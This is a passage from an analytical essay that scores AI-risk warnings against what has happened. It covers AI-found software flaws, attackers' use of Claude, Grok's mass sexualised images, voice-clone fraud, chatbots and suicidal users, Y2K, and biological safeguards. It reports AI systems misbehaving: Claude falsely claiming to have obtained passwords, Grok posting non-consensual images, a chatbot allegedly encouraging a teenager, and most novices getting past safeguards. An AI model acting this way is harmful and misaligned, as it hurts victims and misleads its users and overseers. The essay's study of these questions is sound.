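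The 1.4% figure divides the number of exploited flaws, old and new, by the number of new flaws alone, so it is also not quite the chance that attackers will use a new flaw. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) shows that 148 of the 495 exploited flaws, or 30%, had been public for more than a year before the first sign of exploitation. The 1.4% could fall even while attacks increased if researchers used AI to list thousands of obscure flaws that no attacker wanted.

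Attackers are also getting faster. The median time between a flaw's publication and its exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026, as the NCSC had forecast. One likely reason is that attackers can learn what was wrong from a published fix, and AI can help them work out how to exploit the flaw. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reported that in Anthropic's tests, Mythos Preview did in hours what had taken weeks. Google's researchers wrote only that it was "possible" real attackers found AI a more efficient way to exploit published flaws.

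VulnCheck argues that the danger "isn't adding up" because attackers have used only two of the 442 flaws credited to Anthropic. At the overall exploitation rate of 1.4%, about six would be expected. But defenders heard about these flaws first, and Anthropic created Glasswing to keep attackers from using them. Anthropic's warning was about the flaws that attackers would find with similar models. Those flaws would not be credited to Anthropic, and the public might learn of them only after an attack.

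### The backlog of unfixed flaws

Finding a software flaw protects users only once the flaw is fixed. Anthropic (2026) lists 37,966 possible flaws that its models had found in open-source software by 2 November. Outside security firms had checked 6,376 of them and confirmed 94.2%. Anthropic had reported 5,087 to maintainers, who had fixed 629.

VulnCheck's review counts far fewer fixes, 217. Cornelißen traced the difference to how fixes are counted. The 217 are findings that Anthropic's public ledger marks as fixed, while the 629 include every reported flaw for which Anthropic knows of a published fix, whether or not the maintainer replied. VulnCheck complains that Anthropic recorded only 15 more fixes between September and November, but the broader count rose by 208, from 421 to 629.

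Maintainers are falling behind even on the broader measure. In June, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, they had fixed 97 of 1,596 reported flaws, or 6%. By November they had fixed 12%, but the number still waiting had grown from about 1,500 to about 4,460. Some of those waiting are not real flaws, because Anthropic had sent 3,225 of the reports without an outside check, some of them at the maintainers' request. Anthropic says in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that it is "bottlenecked on our human capacity" to check what its models find.

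The number of duplicates in the ledger rose from 2 to about 1,650 in two months. VulnCheck had warned in September that the longer Anthropic held on to its findings, the more likely other people were to find the same flaws. If many of the duplicates arose that way, people can find these flaws without Anthropic's models. That would weaken the case that Mythos was unique, but strengthen the warning that attackers would soon be able to find them too.

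### Attacks by people using AI

Two of the best-documented cases date from 2025, before Mythos, and Anthropic discovered both on its own systems. In August it reported that one criminal had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including hospitals and emergency services, and demand money to keep it private. In November it reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack about thirty companies and government agencies, and had broken into a few. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, with people making the main decisions. Claude also made things up, and sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work.

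CrowdStrike, a security company and one of Glasswing's partners, has since described people using AI to steal from South Korean banks. Such a theft can be serious for a bank and its customers, but it does far less harm than stopping a country's payments would.

In each of these cases, someone used AI in an attack on real victims, but how much the AI added is less certain. A state-sponsored group can hire skilled hackers, so Claude may mainly have saved it time. AI probably helped the lone criminal more, since extorting 17 organisations would ordinarily have taken a team.

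AI can also contribute to an attack even if the attackers don't use it. In early 2026, a research company's AI agent found a serious flaw in software made by BeyondTrust. Within four days of the flaw's publication, Google saw one group of attackers exploiting it, and five more groups followed within the week. Those attackers may not have used AI. Without the AI agent, the flaw might have stayed hidden longer, although attackers could also have found it first, before a fix existed.

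None of these sources can give the total number of AI-assisted attacks. Anthropic sees only what people do with its own models, and a victim usually can't tell whether the intruder used a chatbot. A VulnCheck researcher said in Poireault (2026), *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*, that as of July AI was still helping people who look for flaws more than people who exploit them. That was before the apparent jump in exploitation in the second half of the year.

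### Capability, harm and mass harm

Anthropic correctly warned that AI had become very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. AISI's tests, the maintainers' testimony and the many newly recorded flaws all support that claim. Anthropic's forecast that the ability would spread was also sound, since AISI found only a month later that GPT-5.5 was well ahead of the earlier trend. The evidence that Mythos was far better than every other model is weaker, and Anthropic overstated the severity of the flaws it had found.

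The warnings about harm have partly come true. People have used AI in thefts and extortion, and in 2026 attackers exploited more software flaws than the year before, and did so sooner. AI probably contributed to the increase, but nobody has measured by how much. The known harm so far is spread across attacks on individual organisations.

No publicly documented AI-assisted attack had caused mass harm by the end of November 2026. Fewer than eight months earlier, Anthropic had written that the consequences for public safety and national security "could be severe", without giving a date or a probability. Eight months without such an attack is little evidence against an estimated risk of 10% a year, which implies a 93% chance of no attack in that time. It is stronger evidence against an estimate of 90% within a year, which implies only a 22% chance of no attack in eight months. The period covered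 by the NCSC's later forecasts has not ended, and some forecasters expect a major attack in 2027.

Others made stronger claims than Anthropic did. The New York Times columnist Thomas Friedman, whom Newport quotes, wrote that if Mythos became widely available, "every criminal actor, terrorist organization and country" could hack any major infrastructure system. Customers have been able to buy a Mythos model since the summer, and no such attacks are known to have happened. That counts against Friedman's prediction for a model that has safeguards and runs on its maker's computers. It is much weaker evidence about an equally capable open-weight model, because anyone could remove its safeguards.

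## Harms that the best-known warnings did not stress

A list of famous warnings leaves out the misses, so to find them a scorer has to work from harms back to warnings.

The scorer starts with a list of the largest documented harms from generative AI. The best lists come from organisations that had other reasons to keep count, such as abuse hotlines, police forces and courts. For each harm, the scorer then looks for who predicted it first, exactly what they predicted, and how much notice people took. A harm that nobody predicted is a true miss, which better forecasting might prevent. If somebody predicted it but the prominent warnings left it out, people overlooked a correct warning, which calls for paying attention to different forecasters.

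Lists of harms need checking too. The incident monitor of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, is a convenient starting point, but its entry *Grok AI Generates Millions of Harmful Deepfake Images* (2026) has an AI-written summary that presents as fact a figure researchers had extrapolated from a sample.

Hindsight is a bigger problem. If 200 little-known specialists each name five dangers, some of their 1,000 predictions will come true, and a scorer who starts with a harm that happened and looks back for warnings of it will find only those. Finding that one of these specialists foresaw a harm therefore doesn't show that little-known forecasters are more reliable than famous ones.

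### Fake sexual images

The journalist Samantha Cole reported in December 2017 that people were using AI to put actresses' faces into pornography. In 2019 the Dutch company Deeptrace counted 14,678 deepfake videos online and found that 96% were pornographic, made without the consent of the women in them. At the time, politicians and newspapers worried mostly about elections. Danielle Citron had campaigned for years against the publication of intimate images without consent, but Meneses's collection of warnings for 2020 quotes her on deepfakes tipping an election.

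The longest-running figures on children come from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child sexual abuse images online and gets them removed. IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* gives totals for 2025 and for 2024 and 2025 combined, and the 2024 figures are the difference between the two. The 2026 figure is from bdnews24's *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026* (2026).

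| Period | AI-made still images | AI-made videos |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | About 7,000 | 13 |
| 2025 | 4,586 | 3,443 |
| January to June 2026 | 6,310 | – |

The first half of 2026 produced more images than all of 2025, as reported in October, but 2025 was a low year for still images, perhaps because offenders had moved to video when several open-source video models came out. The increase over 2024 is smaller but still large. At the pace of its first half, 2026 would end with about 12,600 images, 80% more than in 2024. IWF acknowledges that its totals depend partly on where its analysts look. The severity of the material depends less on how much they find. IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) put 65% of the AI videos in the most serious legal category, compared with 43% of other criminal videos.

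The American figures look far more dramatic, but most of the 2025 reports came from Amazon. *Generative AI (GAI)*, from NCMEC, the centre that receives such reports in the United States, counts 4,700 reports linked to generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. Amazon sent 1.1 million of the 2025 reports after scanning pictures from the public web that it meant to use for training AI. After having people review them, it decided that 99.6% were false positives and withdrew those. According to Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, Amazon had said that none of its reports concerned AI-generated material.

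Excluding Amazon's, there were about 400,000 reports, still six times the 2024 total. Just over 7,000 of these concerned people making or possessing AI-made abuse images, and another 30,000 concerned attempts to make them by uploading a file and typing instructions. In a further 145,000, people had used AI on an abuse file without typing instructions. NCMEC also knows of more than 275 real children who were directly victimised in this way in 2024 and 2025, often by offenders who knew them.

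Children in Britain can report sexual images of themselves to the service Report Remove. In the first half of 2026, it received 420 reports of images that the children believed were fake, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*. Some of those fakes may have been made with ordinary editing software.

#### Nine days of Grok

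The largest known episode began on 31 December 2025, when Elon Musk shared a picture of himself in a bikini made by Grok, the chatbot built into his social network X. Large numbers of users then asked Grok to undress women and children in photographs, and Grok posted the results publicly. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported in the New York Times article *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok produced more than 4.4 million images in nine days, up from about 312,000 in the previous nine.

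Several groups estimated how many of these images were sexual:

| Who counted | What they counted | Share of images |
|---|---|---|
| The New York Times | Sexualised images of women | At least 41%, or 1.8 million |
| AI Forensics | People in minimal attire | 53% |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | Sexualised images of anyone, including people in swimwear | 65%, or about 3 million |

The figures differ largely because they rely on different definitions. The broadest definition would have included Musk's own bikini picture. The figures also don't show how many of the people pictured had consented, though complaints from women on X leave no doubt that many had not. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) found that 81% of the people in minimal attire appeared to be women.

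The Center for Countering Digital Hate also estimated that Grok had made over 23,000 sexualised images of children. It found 101 in a random sample of 20,000 images, or about 0.5%, and applied that share to the full set. Allowing only for sampling error, the true figure would be between roughly 19,000 and 28,000. That range does not account for mistakes in judging who was a child.

Even the lowest estimate comes to about 140 sexualised images of women a minute. Apps that undress people in photographs already existed, so Grok added little to people's ability to make any one picture. It mainly made the process easier and gave the pictures an audience. Election fakes had mostly failed for lack of distribution, but Grok published its images on a social network with hundreds of millions of users. Unlike a political fake, which works only if people believe it, a sexual fake can humiliate its target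 even when everyone knows it is fake.

American consumer groups had specifically warned of this harm in August 2025, when they asked regulators to investigate a "spicy" mode in Grok's image generator that produced sexual pictures of real people. X restricted image-making to paying users on 8 January 2026. It then barred users from asking Grok's public account for images of real people in revealing clothing, but Grok's own app and website still made sexual content in private. The British regulator Ofcom (2026) opened an investigation on 12 January and kept it open after X announced the changes.

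#### The European ban

A European Union ban on AI systems that make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their explicit consent, or that make child sexual abuse material, took effect on 2 December 2026. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Nine of the ten leading "nudification" sites were still online that afternoon, according to *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (NewsIreland.EU, 2026). Lena Schilling, an Austrian member of the European Parliament who has been a target of deepfakes, compared an unenforced ban to "a speed limit without speed cameras". The ten sites had drawn more than 38 million visits in October, over six million of them from the EU.

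The EU's ban on AI nudifiers has been in force for only one day, too short a time to judge it, but enforcement will be difficult. A site can claim to require consent, and Mantzarlis (2026) notes in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* that outsiders cannot verify the sites' safeguards.

Schilling's colleagues are affected too. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members and found that one in six women were "depicted in or associated with" deepfake pornography. Fewer were affected than that figure suggests. Only eight women, or about one in 35, appeared in sexual fakes that were still online. Many of the others had their official portrait on a page that linked to a nudification tool, or were linked to deepfakes only by search engine traces, some of which may never have led to an image.

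The warning about fake sexual images was correct, but people overlooked it. Deeptrace's 2019 count showed that most deepfakes were sexual, though Deeptrace did not forecast millions of such images in nine days.

### Cloned voices and faked video calls

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a February 2018 paper by 26 researchers, warned that criminals would use synthetic speech to impersonate people. Two of the researchers, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, helped to announce GPT-2 a year later. In the first well-known case, in 2019, the chief executive of a British energy firm transferred €220,000 at the request of a caller who sounded like the head of its German parent company. The US Federal Trade Commission held a public workshop on voice cloning in January 2020.

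In the best-known case so far, in early 2024, an employee of the engineering company Arup in Hong Kong sent thieves the equivalent of $25 million after a video call with fake versions of the chief financial officer and several colleagues.

National totals are much harder to interpret because they include frauds that didn't need AI. In 2024, businesses and individuals told the FBI they had lost $2.8 billion to schemes that used hacked or imitated business accounts, and Americans told the Federal Trade Commission they had lost nearly $3 billion to impostors of all kinds. In its report on 2025, the FBI separately counted more than 22,000 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of about $893 million, or roughly 4% of the nearly $21 billion that victims reported for all internet crime.

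That 4% depends on what victims noticed. Someone who heard a perfect copy of her grandson's voice on a bad line may never suspect AI, and someone who fell for an ordinary impostor may prefer to think that only AI could have fooled him. Many victims don't report the crime. The figure also covers all AI-assisted scams, not only those using voices and video calls, and includes any money the same swindlers would have taken without AI. If they would have taken half of it anyway, AI added about $450 million.

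Forecasts are even less precise. The consultancy Deloitte forecast in 2024 that generative AI could raise American fraud losses to $40 billion by 2027, from $12.3 billion in 2023. The 2023 figure was for fraud in general, most of which involved no AI, though people sometimes quote both numbers as losses from deepfakes. If losses reach $40 billion, somebody will still have to work out how much of the increase AI caused.

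The 2018 warning about voice fraud was right about the method, but it gave no estimate of the losses, so it deserves credit only for naming the danger. Banks and regulators took some notice. Voice fraud was overlooked only by comparison with elections and pathogens, which drew far more attention from politicians.

### People in distress who confide in chatbots

The oldest relevant warning is from Joseph Weizenbaum, who built ELIZA, a simple conversational program, at MIT in the 1960s. It alarmed him that people confided in it, and in 1976 he wrote that even brief exposure could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". In 2020 the French company Nabla tested GPT-3 as a medical chatbot, and it told a pretend patient who asked about suicide to go ahead. In 2023 the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard suggested that chatbots might feed the delusions of people prone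 to psychosis.

None of this drew nearly as much attention as bioweapons did. Lawsuits brought the harm to wide public notice. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, after the death of her 14-year-old son. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, who was 16, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him and discouraged him from turning to his family. OpenAI denied responsibility and said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. More families sued that autumn. Character.AI agreed to settle with Garcia and others in January 2026, so no trial would decide whether its chatbots had caused the harm.

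Lawsuits can show in detail what a chatbot wrote to one person, but not what that person would have done without it. The families who sue are also not a random sample of users, since someone whom a chatbot talked out of suicide has no reason to go to court.

Company statistics have the opposite weakness: they cover all users but contain little detail. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million and 560,000 people. These figures show how many people in trouble talk to ChatGPT, but they don't measure whether it helps or harms them.

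Individual suicides among ChatGPT's users reveal little about whether the chatbot raises or lowers the number of suicides overall. Worldwide, about 9 people in every 100,000 die by suicide each year. If ChatGPT's users were typical, about 70,000 of them would die by suicide each year even if the chatbot had no effect, and many would have used it in their last weeks. If the chatbot raised or lowered that number by 1%, there would be about 700 more or fewer deaths a year, a change too small to detect in national statistics.

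Experiments could provide better evidence, but they have mostly measured milder outcomes. In 2025 researchers at OpenAI and MIT followed nearly 1,000 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it most were lonelier and more dependent on it. However, the researchers randomly assigned the kind of conversation, not the amount of use, so lonely people may simply have talked to it more.

The evidence is firmer for one fault, which OpenAI admitted in August 2025: ChatGPT's safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, the kind a person in distress is likely to have. Weizenbaum had foreseen that people would become attached to chatbots, but he could hardly have foreseen this fault, and nobody prominent seems to have warned that hundreds of millions of people would soon have a general-purpose chatbot to confide in. Of the harms considered here, this is the one the warnings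 came closest to missing entirely, and its size is the least certain.

### Whether catastrophe crowds out present harm

People often explain such oversights by saying that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from present harms. The journal Nature argued in a June 2023 editorial that people should stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI was already doing damage.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested whether warnings of catastrophe distract people from AI's immediate harms in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants saw headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, and others saw headlines about its immediate harms or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe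 but no less worried about harms such as bias and misinformation. Participants in every group were more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

This is good evidence against the simplest version of the claim, that people have a fixed amount of worry. But a headline in a survey takes very little effort to read, whereas newspapers have limited front-page space and parliamentary committees have limited time. Research on the Covid pandemic suggests that this difference matters. Sisco and colleagues (2023) found little sign that worry about the virus had reduced worry about climate change, but people did pay less attention to the climate, for example on Twitter. One risk could therefore crowd out another in newsrooms and legislatures even though it doesn't make people worry less about the other.

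The history of fake sexual images only partly fits the claim that warnings of AI catastrophe crowded out other harms. People were already neglecting the problem in 2019, four years before those warnings became front-page news, and the main legislation came afterwards. Shultz and colleagues noted that by October 2026 both the United States and Britain required platforms to remove such images within 48 hours. If the warnings had been crowding the subject out, lawmakers should have done less after 2023, but they did more. In 2019, the fear that deepfakes would upset elections overshadowed pornographic deepfakes. There are also simpler reasons for the delay. Most of the victims were women, many of the sites were small and offshore, and the law left it to victims to find the images and complain.

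No experiment has measured what politicians would have done about these images if nobody had mentioned extinction. The available evidence suggests that catastrophic warnings don't make the public care less about present harms, but it doesn't show whether the warnings sometimes take up officials' time.

### Harm without a single large event

All of these harms are diffuse. Even the Grok episode, which one company could have stopped on the first day, hurt people individually and was not the mass harm that others had predicted.

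Diffuse harms are easier to learn from than rare disasters. A hotline, for example, gets new figures every six months, so an analyst who predicts a doubling can find out within a year or two whether she was right.

Safeguards designed around disasters can miss diffuse harms. Suppose a company agrees to withdraw a chatbot if it contributes to any single event that kills 100 people. If it caused 700 additional suicides a year, scattered over dozens of countries, those deaths would not trigger the withdrawal. A limit on yearly deaths could cover them if someone found a way to count them.

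## How to tell a false alarm from a harm that was prevented

When a predicted harm does not occur, the people who predicted it can say that their warning worked. They may be right, since the warning may have persuaded people to take precautions that prevented the harm. But the harm would also not have occurred if the warning was mistaken, so its absence doesn't show which explanation is correct.

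### The Year 2000 problem

The standard example is the Year 2000 problem, or Y2K. Early programmers saved storage space by writing years with two digits, so a computer might read "00" as 1900. In the late 1990s many experts warned that computers would fail around the world on 1 January 2000. Slate's *Was Y2K a Waste?* puts worldwide spending on preparations at about $300 billion to $500 billion. The day passed with only minor trouble. In *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), the US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem judged that the money had been necessary, but in *The Y2K scare* (2005), the Australian economist John Quiggin argued that most of it had been wasted.

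American experience alone could not settle the argument. The United States had made the repairs, and as Quiggin pointed out, people could always credit a quiet outcome to them. He therefore looked at places that had done little. Italy's official Y2K body did not meet until February 1999, eastern Europe almost entirely ignored the problem, and many small firms made no preparations. A British task force had advised travellers to avoid Italy and Germany for five weeks around the new year. Yet none of these places had serious failures.

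This comparison works only if Italy went without repairs, and it may not have. Umpleby (2001) reports in *Why the Century Date Change Occurred So Smoothly* that when Italy's coordinator began checking with the main utilities, they told him, "It's been fixed." Multinational companies had apparently been working with the utilities, and nobody had told the government.

A hypothetical example shows how much this weakens Quiggin's evidence. Suppose an analyst initially puts the chance that the danger was real at 50%. If it was real, a country that made repairs had a 95% chance of a quiet new year, and a country that made none had a 10% chance. If the danger wasn't real, every country was certain to have a quiet new year. A quiet new year should lower her estimate only to 49% if the country made repairs, but to 9% if it made none. If there is an even chance that someone secretly made repairs in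 the second country, her estimate should fall only to 34%.

Other evidence about Y2K does not depend on comparing countries. In late 1998 and early 1999, forecasters expected 2% to 3% of embedded chips, the small computers built into equipment such as lifts and power stations, to fail. According to the Senate committee, tests in the last months of 1999 pointed to a rate of 0.001%, at least 2,000 times lower. If those tests covered chips that nobody had repaired, the fear of mass chip failure was a false alarm. Ordinary business software did have the fault. In surveys before the new year, over 70% of American companies said they had already had Y2K glitches. Repairs to this software must have prevented some further trouble, but nobody knows how much, because companies fixed most of the early glitches before the public noticed.

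### Looking for cases without the precaution

Quiggin's method also works for warnings about AI. The scorer looks for places, periods or models where the precaution was absent and checks whether the harm occurred there. She can conclude that the precaution prevented harm only if the harm occurred without it and there was less harm with it. If the harm did not occur even without the precaution, the precaution prevented nothing and the warning was a false alarm. If the harm occurred despite the precaution, the warning was right and the precaution failed.

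Comparing periods can mislead as easily as comparing places. The consultancy Gartner had estimated that 35% of Y2K failures would occur during 1999, when many organisations began their 2000 financial year. That implied about twice as many in 2000. Since no critical system had failed in 1999, Quiggin reasoned that the best estimate for 2000 was zero. But if the expected number for 1999 had been three, there would still have been about a 5% chance of seeing none, and the expected number for 2000 would have been five or six.

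The cases that a scorer compares may also differ in ways that have nothing to do with the precaution:

- The places without it may have had less to lose. The CFO's *Y2K aftermath* (2000) noted that developing countries depended less on computers and were more used to coping when things went wrong. A country where few people want to misuse an AI model is also a poor test of its safeguards.
- They may have received protection from elsewhere. The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax* argues that software patches went out worldwide and protected people who had done nothing. Quiggin replied that if copying others late was good enough for Italy, Australia should have done the same, though somebody had to go first. In an election, a newspaper that exposes a fake protects readers in states with no deepfake law.
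- They may have had a fallback. Umpleby reports that Russian and Ukrainian engineers ran some power plants by hand.
- Their failures may have gone unreported. The Senate committee found that 32 countries had listed no incidents on the official international website, although reliable news services had reported incidents there. Senator Bob Bennett, who chaired the committee, said many people abroad had been too embarrassed to talk about their problems, according to Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*. With an open-weight model, no company can see what users do.

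AI adds a difficulty that Y2K did not have, because the harm would come from people who can try another chatbot if one refuses them. A safeguard can therefore work perfectly on one model without reducing the total harm.

### GPT-2

OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 for nine months as a precaution. That protection ended in late August 2019, when two students published a model of the same size, and OpenAI released the full GPT-2 in November. No visible wave of fake news or fraud followed.

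One important difference between the two periods is that by August, journalists and researchers had spent six months discussing the danger, which might have made readers warier. But readers had little to resist, because OpenAI found almost nobody trying to misuse the model. So withholding GPT-2 did not prevent a wave of misuse, and the narrow warning was a false alarm. Withholding the model may still have prevented a few small abuses, or covert ones that this comparison cannot detect.

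### Stable Diffusion and LLaMA

Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, also planned to release its model in stages. In 2022 it first let people use the model on the company's own computers. The weights leaked 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023). The company then published them on 22 August.

A month later Anna Eshoo, a Democratic member of Congress, asked the White House to consider export controls on such models. Her letter, which Vote Smart reproduces, said people were already using Stable Diffusion to make pornography of real people and had probably used it to make sexual images of children. She also warned of propaganda and disinformation. OpenAI's rival generator, DALL-E 2, blocked these kinds of images. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Moral Panic Over Open-Source Generative AI* (2022) was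 sceptical of such warnings. Because Eshoo named several harms, a single uncontrolled release tests more than one prediction.

The warning about sexual images was right. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found almost 35,000 downloadable models that people had adapted to depict particular individuals, some of them Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers. Users had downloaded these models almost 15 million times since November 2022. Of the 2,000 models that the researchers examined closely, 96% depicted women, and many had descriptions signalling that they were for sexual images. Adapting a model took as few as 20 pictures and about 15 minutes on a good home computer. The download count doesn't show how many images people made, since someone who downloads a model can make any number of images with it or none.

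The Internet Watch Foundation's *Harm without limits* (2026) says that the foundation's earlier forecasts about AI-made child abuse material have come true, though such material is still a small share of all the foundation handles.

Hawkins and colleagues note that filters often make such images harder to produce with closed models. Filters therefore probably prevented some abuse of DALL-E 2, but they did not prevent the harm as a whole, because people who wanted the images could download Stable Diffusion. Keeping a model on the company's own computers is not enough either. Grok ran that way and still produced millions of sexualised images, because its maker did not stop it.

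Civitai, the site that hosted most of the adapted models, did not announce until May 2025 that it would remove all those depicting identifiable people, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Dramatic rise in publicly downloadable deepfake image generators* (2025). It could not remove the copies that people had already downloaded. The warning about sexual images was right, and nobody prevented the harm.

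For political disinformation, the evidence suggests a false alarm rather than a prevented harm. Propagandists had an unrestricted image generator from August 2022, yet lists of AI fakes from the 2024 elections were short, and none of those fakes demonstrably changed a national result.

Meta's language model LLaMA provides a similar test for text. Meta offered it to approved researchers in February 2023, and within days someone had put the full model on a file-sharing network. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wrote to Meta, warning of spam, fraud, malware and harassment (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta*, 2023). They complained that LLaMA would write a message asking someone for money while posing as their son, which ChatGPT refused to do. They conceded that people had misused ChatGPT for fraud and malware even though OpenAI controlled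 it.

Kapoor and Narayanan set out in advance what would count as evidence, which was unusual in this debate. Ten days after Meta announced LLaMA, they wrote in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *The LLaMA Is Out of the Bag* that many experts expected an explosion of scams and disinformation. They said people should rethink the risk if there were still no reports of malicious use after a few months. In another essay for the institute, written after the 2024 US election, they said they had seen no evidence of large-scale voter persuasion attributed to LLaMA or any other language model.

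They had also considered whether misuse might be going unnoticed, but thought this unlikely because journalists had already found many harmless or merely lazy misuses, such as students cheating and people flooding a science fiction magazine with machine-written stories. This argument is weaker than it looks, because competent propagandists try to avoid notice and their work would be harder to find than a flood of magazine submissions.

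Still, a wave of political misinformation large enough to upset elections would have been hard to hide. Control over LLaMA does not explain the absence of such a wave, since that control failed within days. The verdict on fraud is undetermined, because a victim can't tell which model wrote a message, and swindlers who did not use LLaMA may have found ChatGPT more convenient.

### Deepfake laws and election chatbots

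Before the 2024 US election, lawmakers in 20 states passed new restrictions on deceptive AI material in campaigns, according to the R Street Institute, an American think tank that generally favours limited regulation. If these laws had prevented serious disruption, the 30 states that did not pass them should have had more of it, but R Street saw no widespread disruption anywhere.

This comparison is weak evidence that the new laws made little difference, because videos cross state lines and a national campaign may find it easier to follow the strictest law everywhere. States without a deepfake law also had older protections. The Federal Communications Commission fined the man behind the fake Biden call under rules on automated calls that apply whether or not the caller uses AI. A better test would compare similar states before and after one of them passed a law, counting fakes the same way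 in both. R Street asked lawmakers to evaluate whether the restrictions were necessary and effective.

Comparing countries leads to a similar result. Kapoor and Narayanan concluded that AI misinformation had much less impact than people feared in every country that voted in 2024. They did not sort the countries by their laws, but if laws were the main reason the harm stayed small in some countries, it would have had to stay small in the others for different reasons.

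By the 2026 midterms, more states had restrictions, yet spending on AI-made ads had risen sharply. The laws therefore did not keep AI out of ordinary campaigning, though lawmakers may never have meant them to.

Late in the 2024 US campaign, Google and OpenAI took a different precaution and restricted their chatbots from answering questions about the election. Perplexity, a smaller competitor, kept answering and said its product was highly accurate. Researchers could have tested whether the restrictions helped by asking all three chatbots the same questions about polling places and deadlines, then checking where people went after a refusal. Someone who got no answer from ChatGPT might have found the right one on an official website or a wrong one on Perplexity. It is unclear whether the restrictions prevented confusion. They can't explain why deepfakes had so little effect, because a chatbot's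 refusal to discuss polling places doesn't stop anyone from making a fake video.

R Street gives most of the credit to public awareness, arguing that months of news coverage, announcements by celebrities and efforts by election officials had largely removed the element of surprise. If so, the warnings worked, but this is hard to test because nearly everybody heard them, which leaves no unwarned electorate for comparison. The closest substitute is the experiment by Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow, in which warned participants were no better at spotting fakes than unwarned ones. This suggests that the warnings did not make voters good judges of video, but they may still have made journalists and officials quicker to respond.

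R Street also credits Donald Trump's clear victory and Kamala Harris's prompt concession, which left little time for fakes about the vote count. That was luck rather than a precaution. It remains unclear whether the 2024 warnings were a false alarm or the harm was prevented. New laws probably don't explain the calm, though awareness may, and a disputed result might have been a much harder test.

### Refusals and biological weapons

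One possible reason there have been no large chatbot-assisted biological attacks is that chatbots refuse dangerous requests. But in the computer-based study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of the novices who had chatbots reported little difficulty getting information that could be used for either research or misuse, according to the paper's summary.

The body of the paper supports a slightly weaker claim, that 89.6% of participants gave no indication of difficulty in overcoming safeguards. The researchers used language models to analyse mostly free-text responses, so some participants may have met a refusal without mentioning it. Participants were also answering test questions, which may trigger fewer refusals than an open request for a weapon. Only 11% used Claude Opus 4, the first model Anthropic released with its stricter protections.

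Even so, refusals alone are a weak explanation for the absence of attacks. If most novices can get past them, something else must be stopping people, such as difficult laboratory work, a lack of materials or no wish to kill. Active Site's trial supports this view, because nearly all its volunteers failed even with the safety filters switched off. Zhang and colleagues add that a refusal is easy to recognise and may prompt a determined user to look for another route.

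Safeguards may prevent harm even when a few years of data can't show it. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the experts' estimate of the yearly epidemic risk was 1.25% if AI let half of non-experts make influenza virus, and 0.4% if tougher safeguards and DNA screening were also in place. If both estimates were right, these precautions together would prevent one epidemic every 118 years on average. The chance of three years without an epidemic would be 98.8% with the precautions and 96.3% without them, so three such years would be almost no evidence of whether the precautions worked.

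It is unclear whether the warnings about biology were false alarms or whether safeguards prevented harm. It would remain unclear even if researchers could compare the world with an otherwise identical one without safeguards, because both would probably look the same for decades.

### Why a count of bans does not show harm prevented

AI companies publish some evidence, such as OpenAI's reports on covert influence operations and Anthropic's announcement that it had blocked dangerous biological research. These disclosures show that people try to misuse chatbots and that companies catch some of them.

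The number of accounts a company bans doesn't show how much harm the bans prevented. Suppose a company bans 1,000 accounts for writing fraudulent messages. If 800 of the owners carry on with another chatbot, and 150 of the remaining 200 would never have fooled anyone, the bans stopped 50 people who would have succeeded. If all 1,000 would have succeeded and none of them could find another tool, the bans stopped 1,000. The company would report 1,000 banned accounts in both cases.

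A rising number of bans is just as ambiguous. It could mean more people are misusing the model, the company has become better at catching them, or it has widened its rules. A company that never looks for misuse will report no bans.

Some bans also come late. Articles by the seven invented journalists had been appearing for over a year by the time OpenAI announced its ban on the Iranians behind them, so the ban could prevent only later articles. Researchers could check whether it did by looking for new articles under the seven names, or under new names with the same style and contacts.

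In 2023 Kapoor and Narayanan asked companies that host language models to publish audits of how people had used and abused them. To help readers judge whether harm was prevented, such an audit would need to report how far each banned user had got, what the model had contributed, and whether the user carried on elsewhere. A company can often answer the first two questions from its own records, but it would need help from competitors and the police to answer the third.

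## How to add up the record and what it can show

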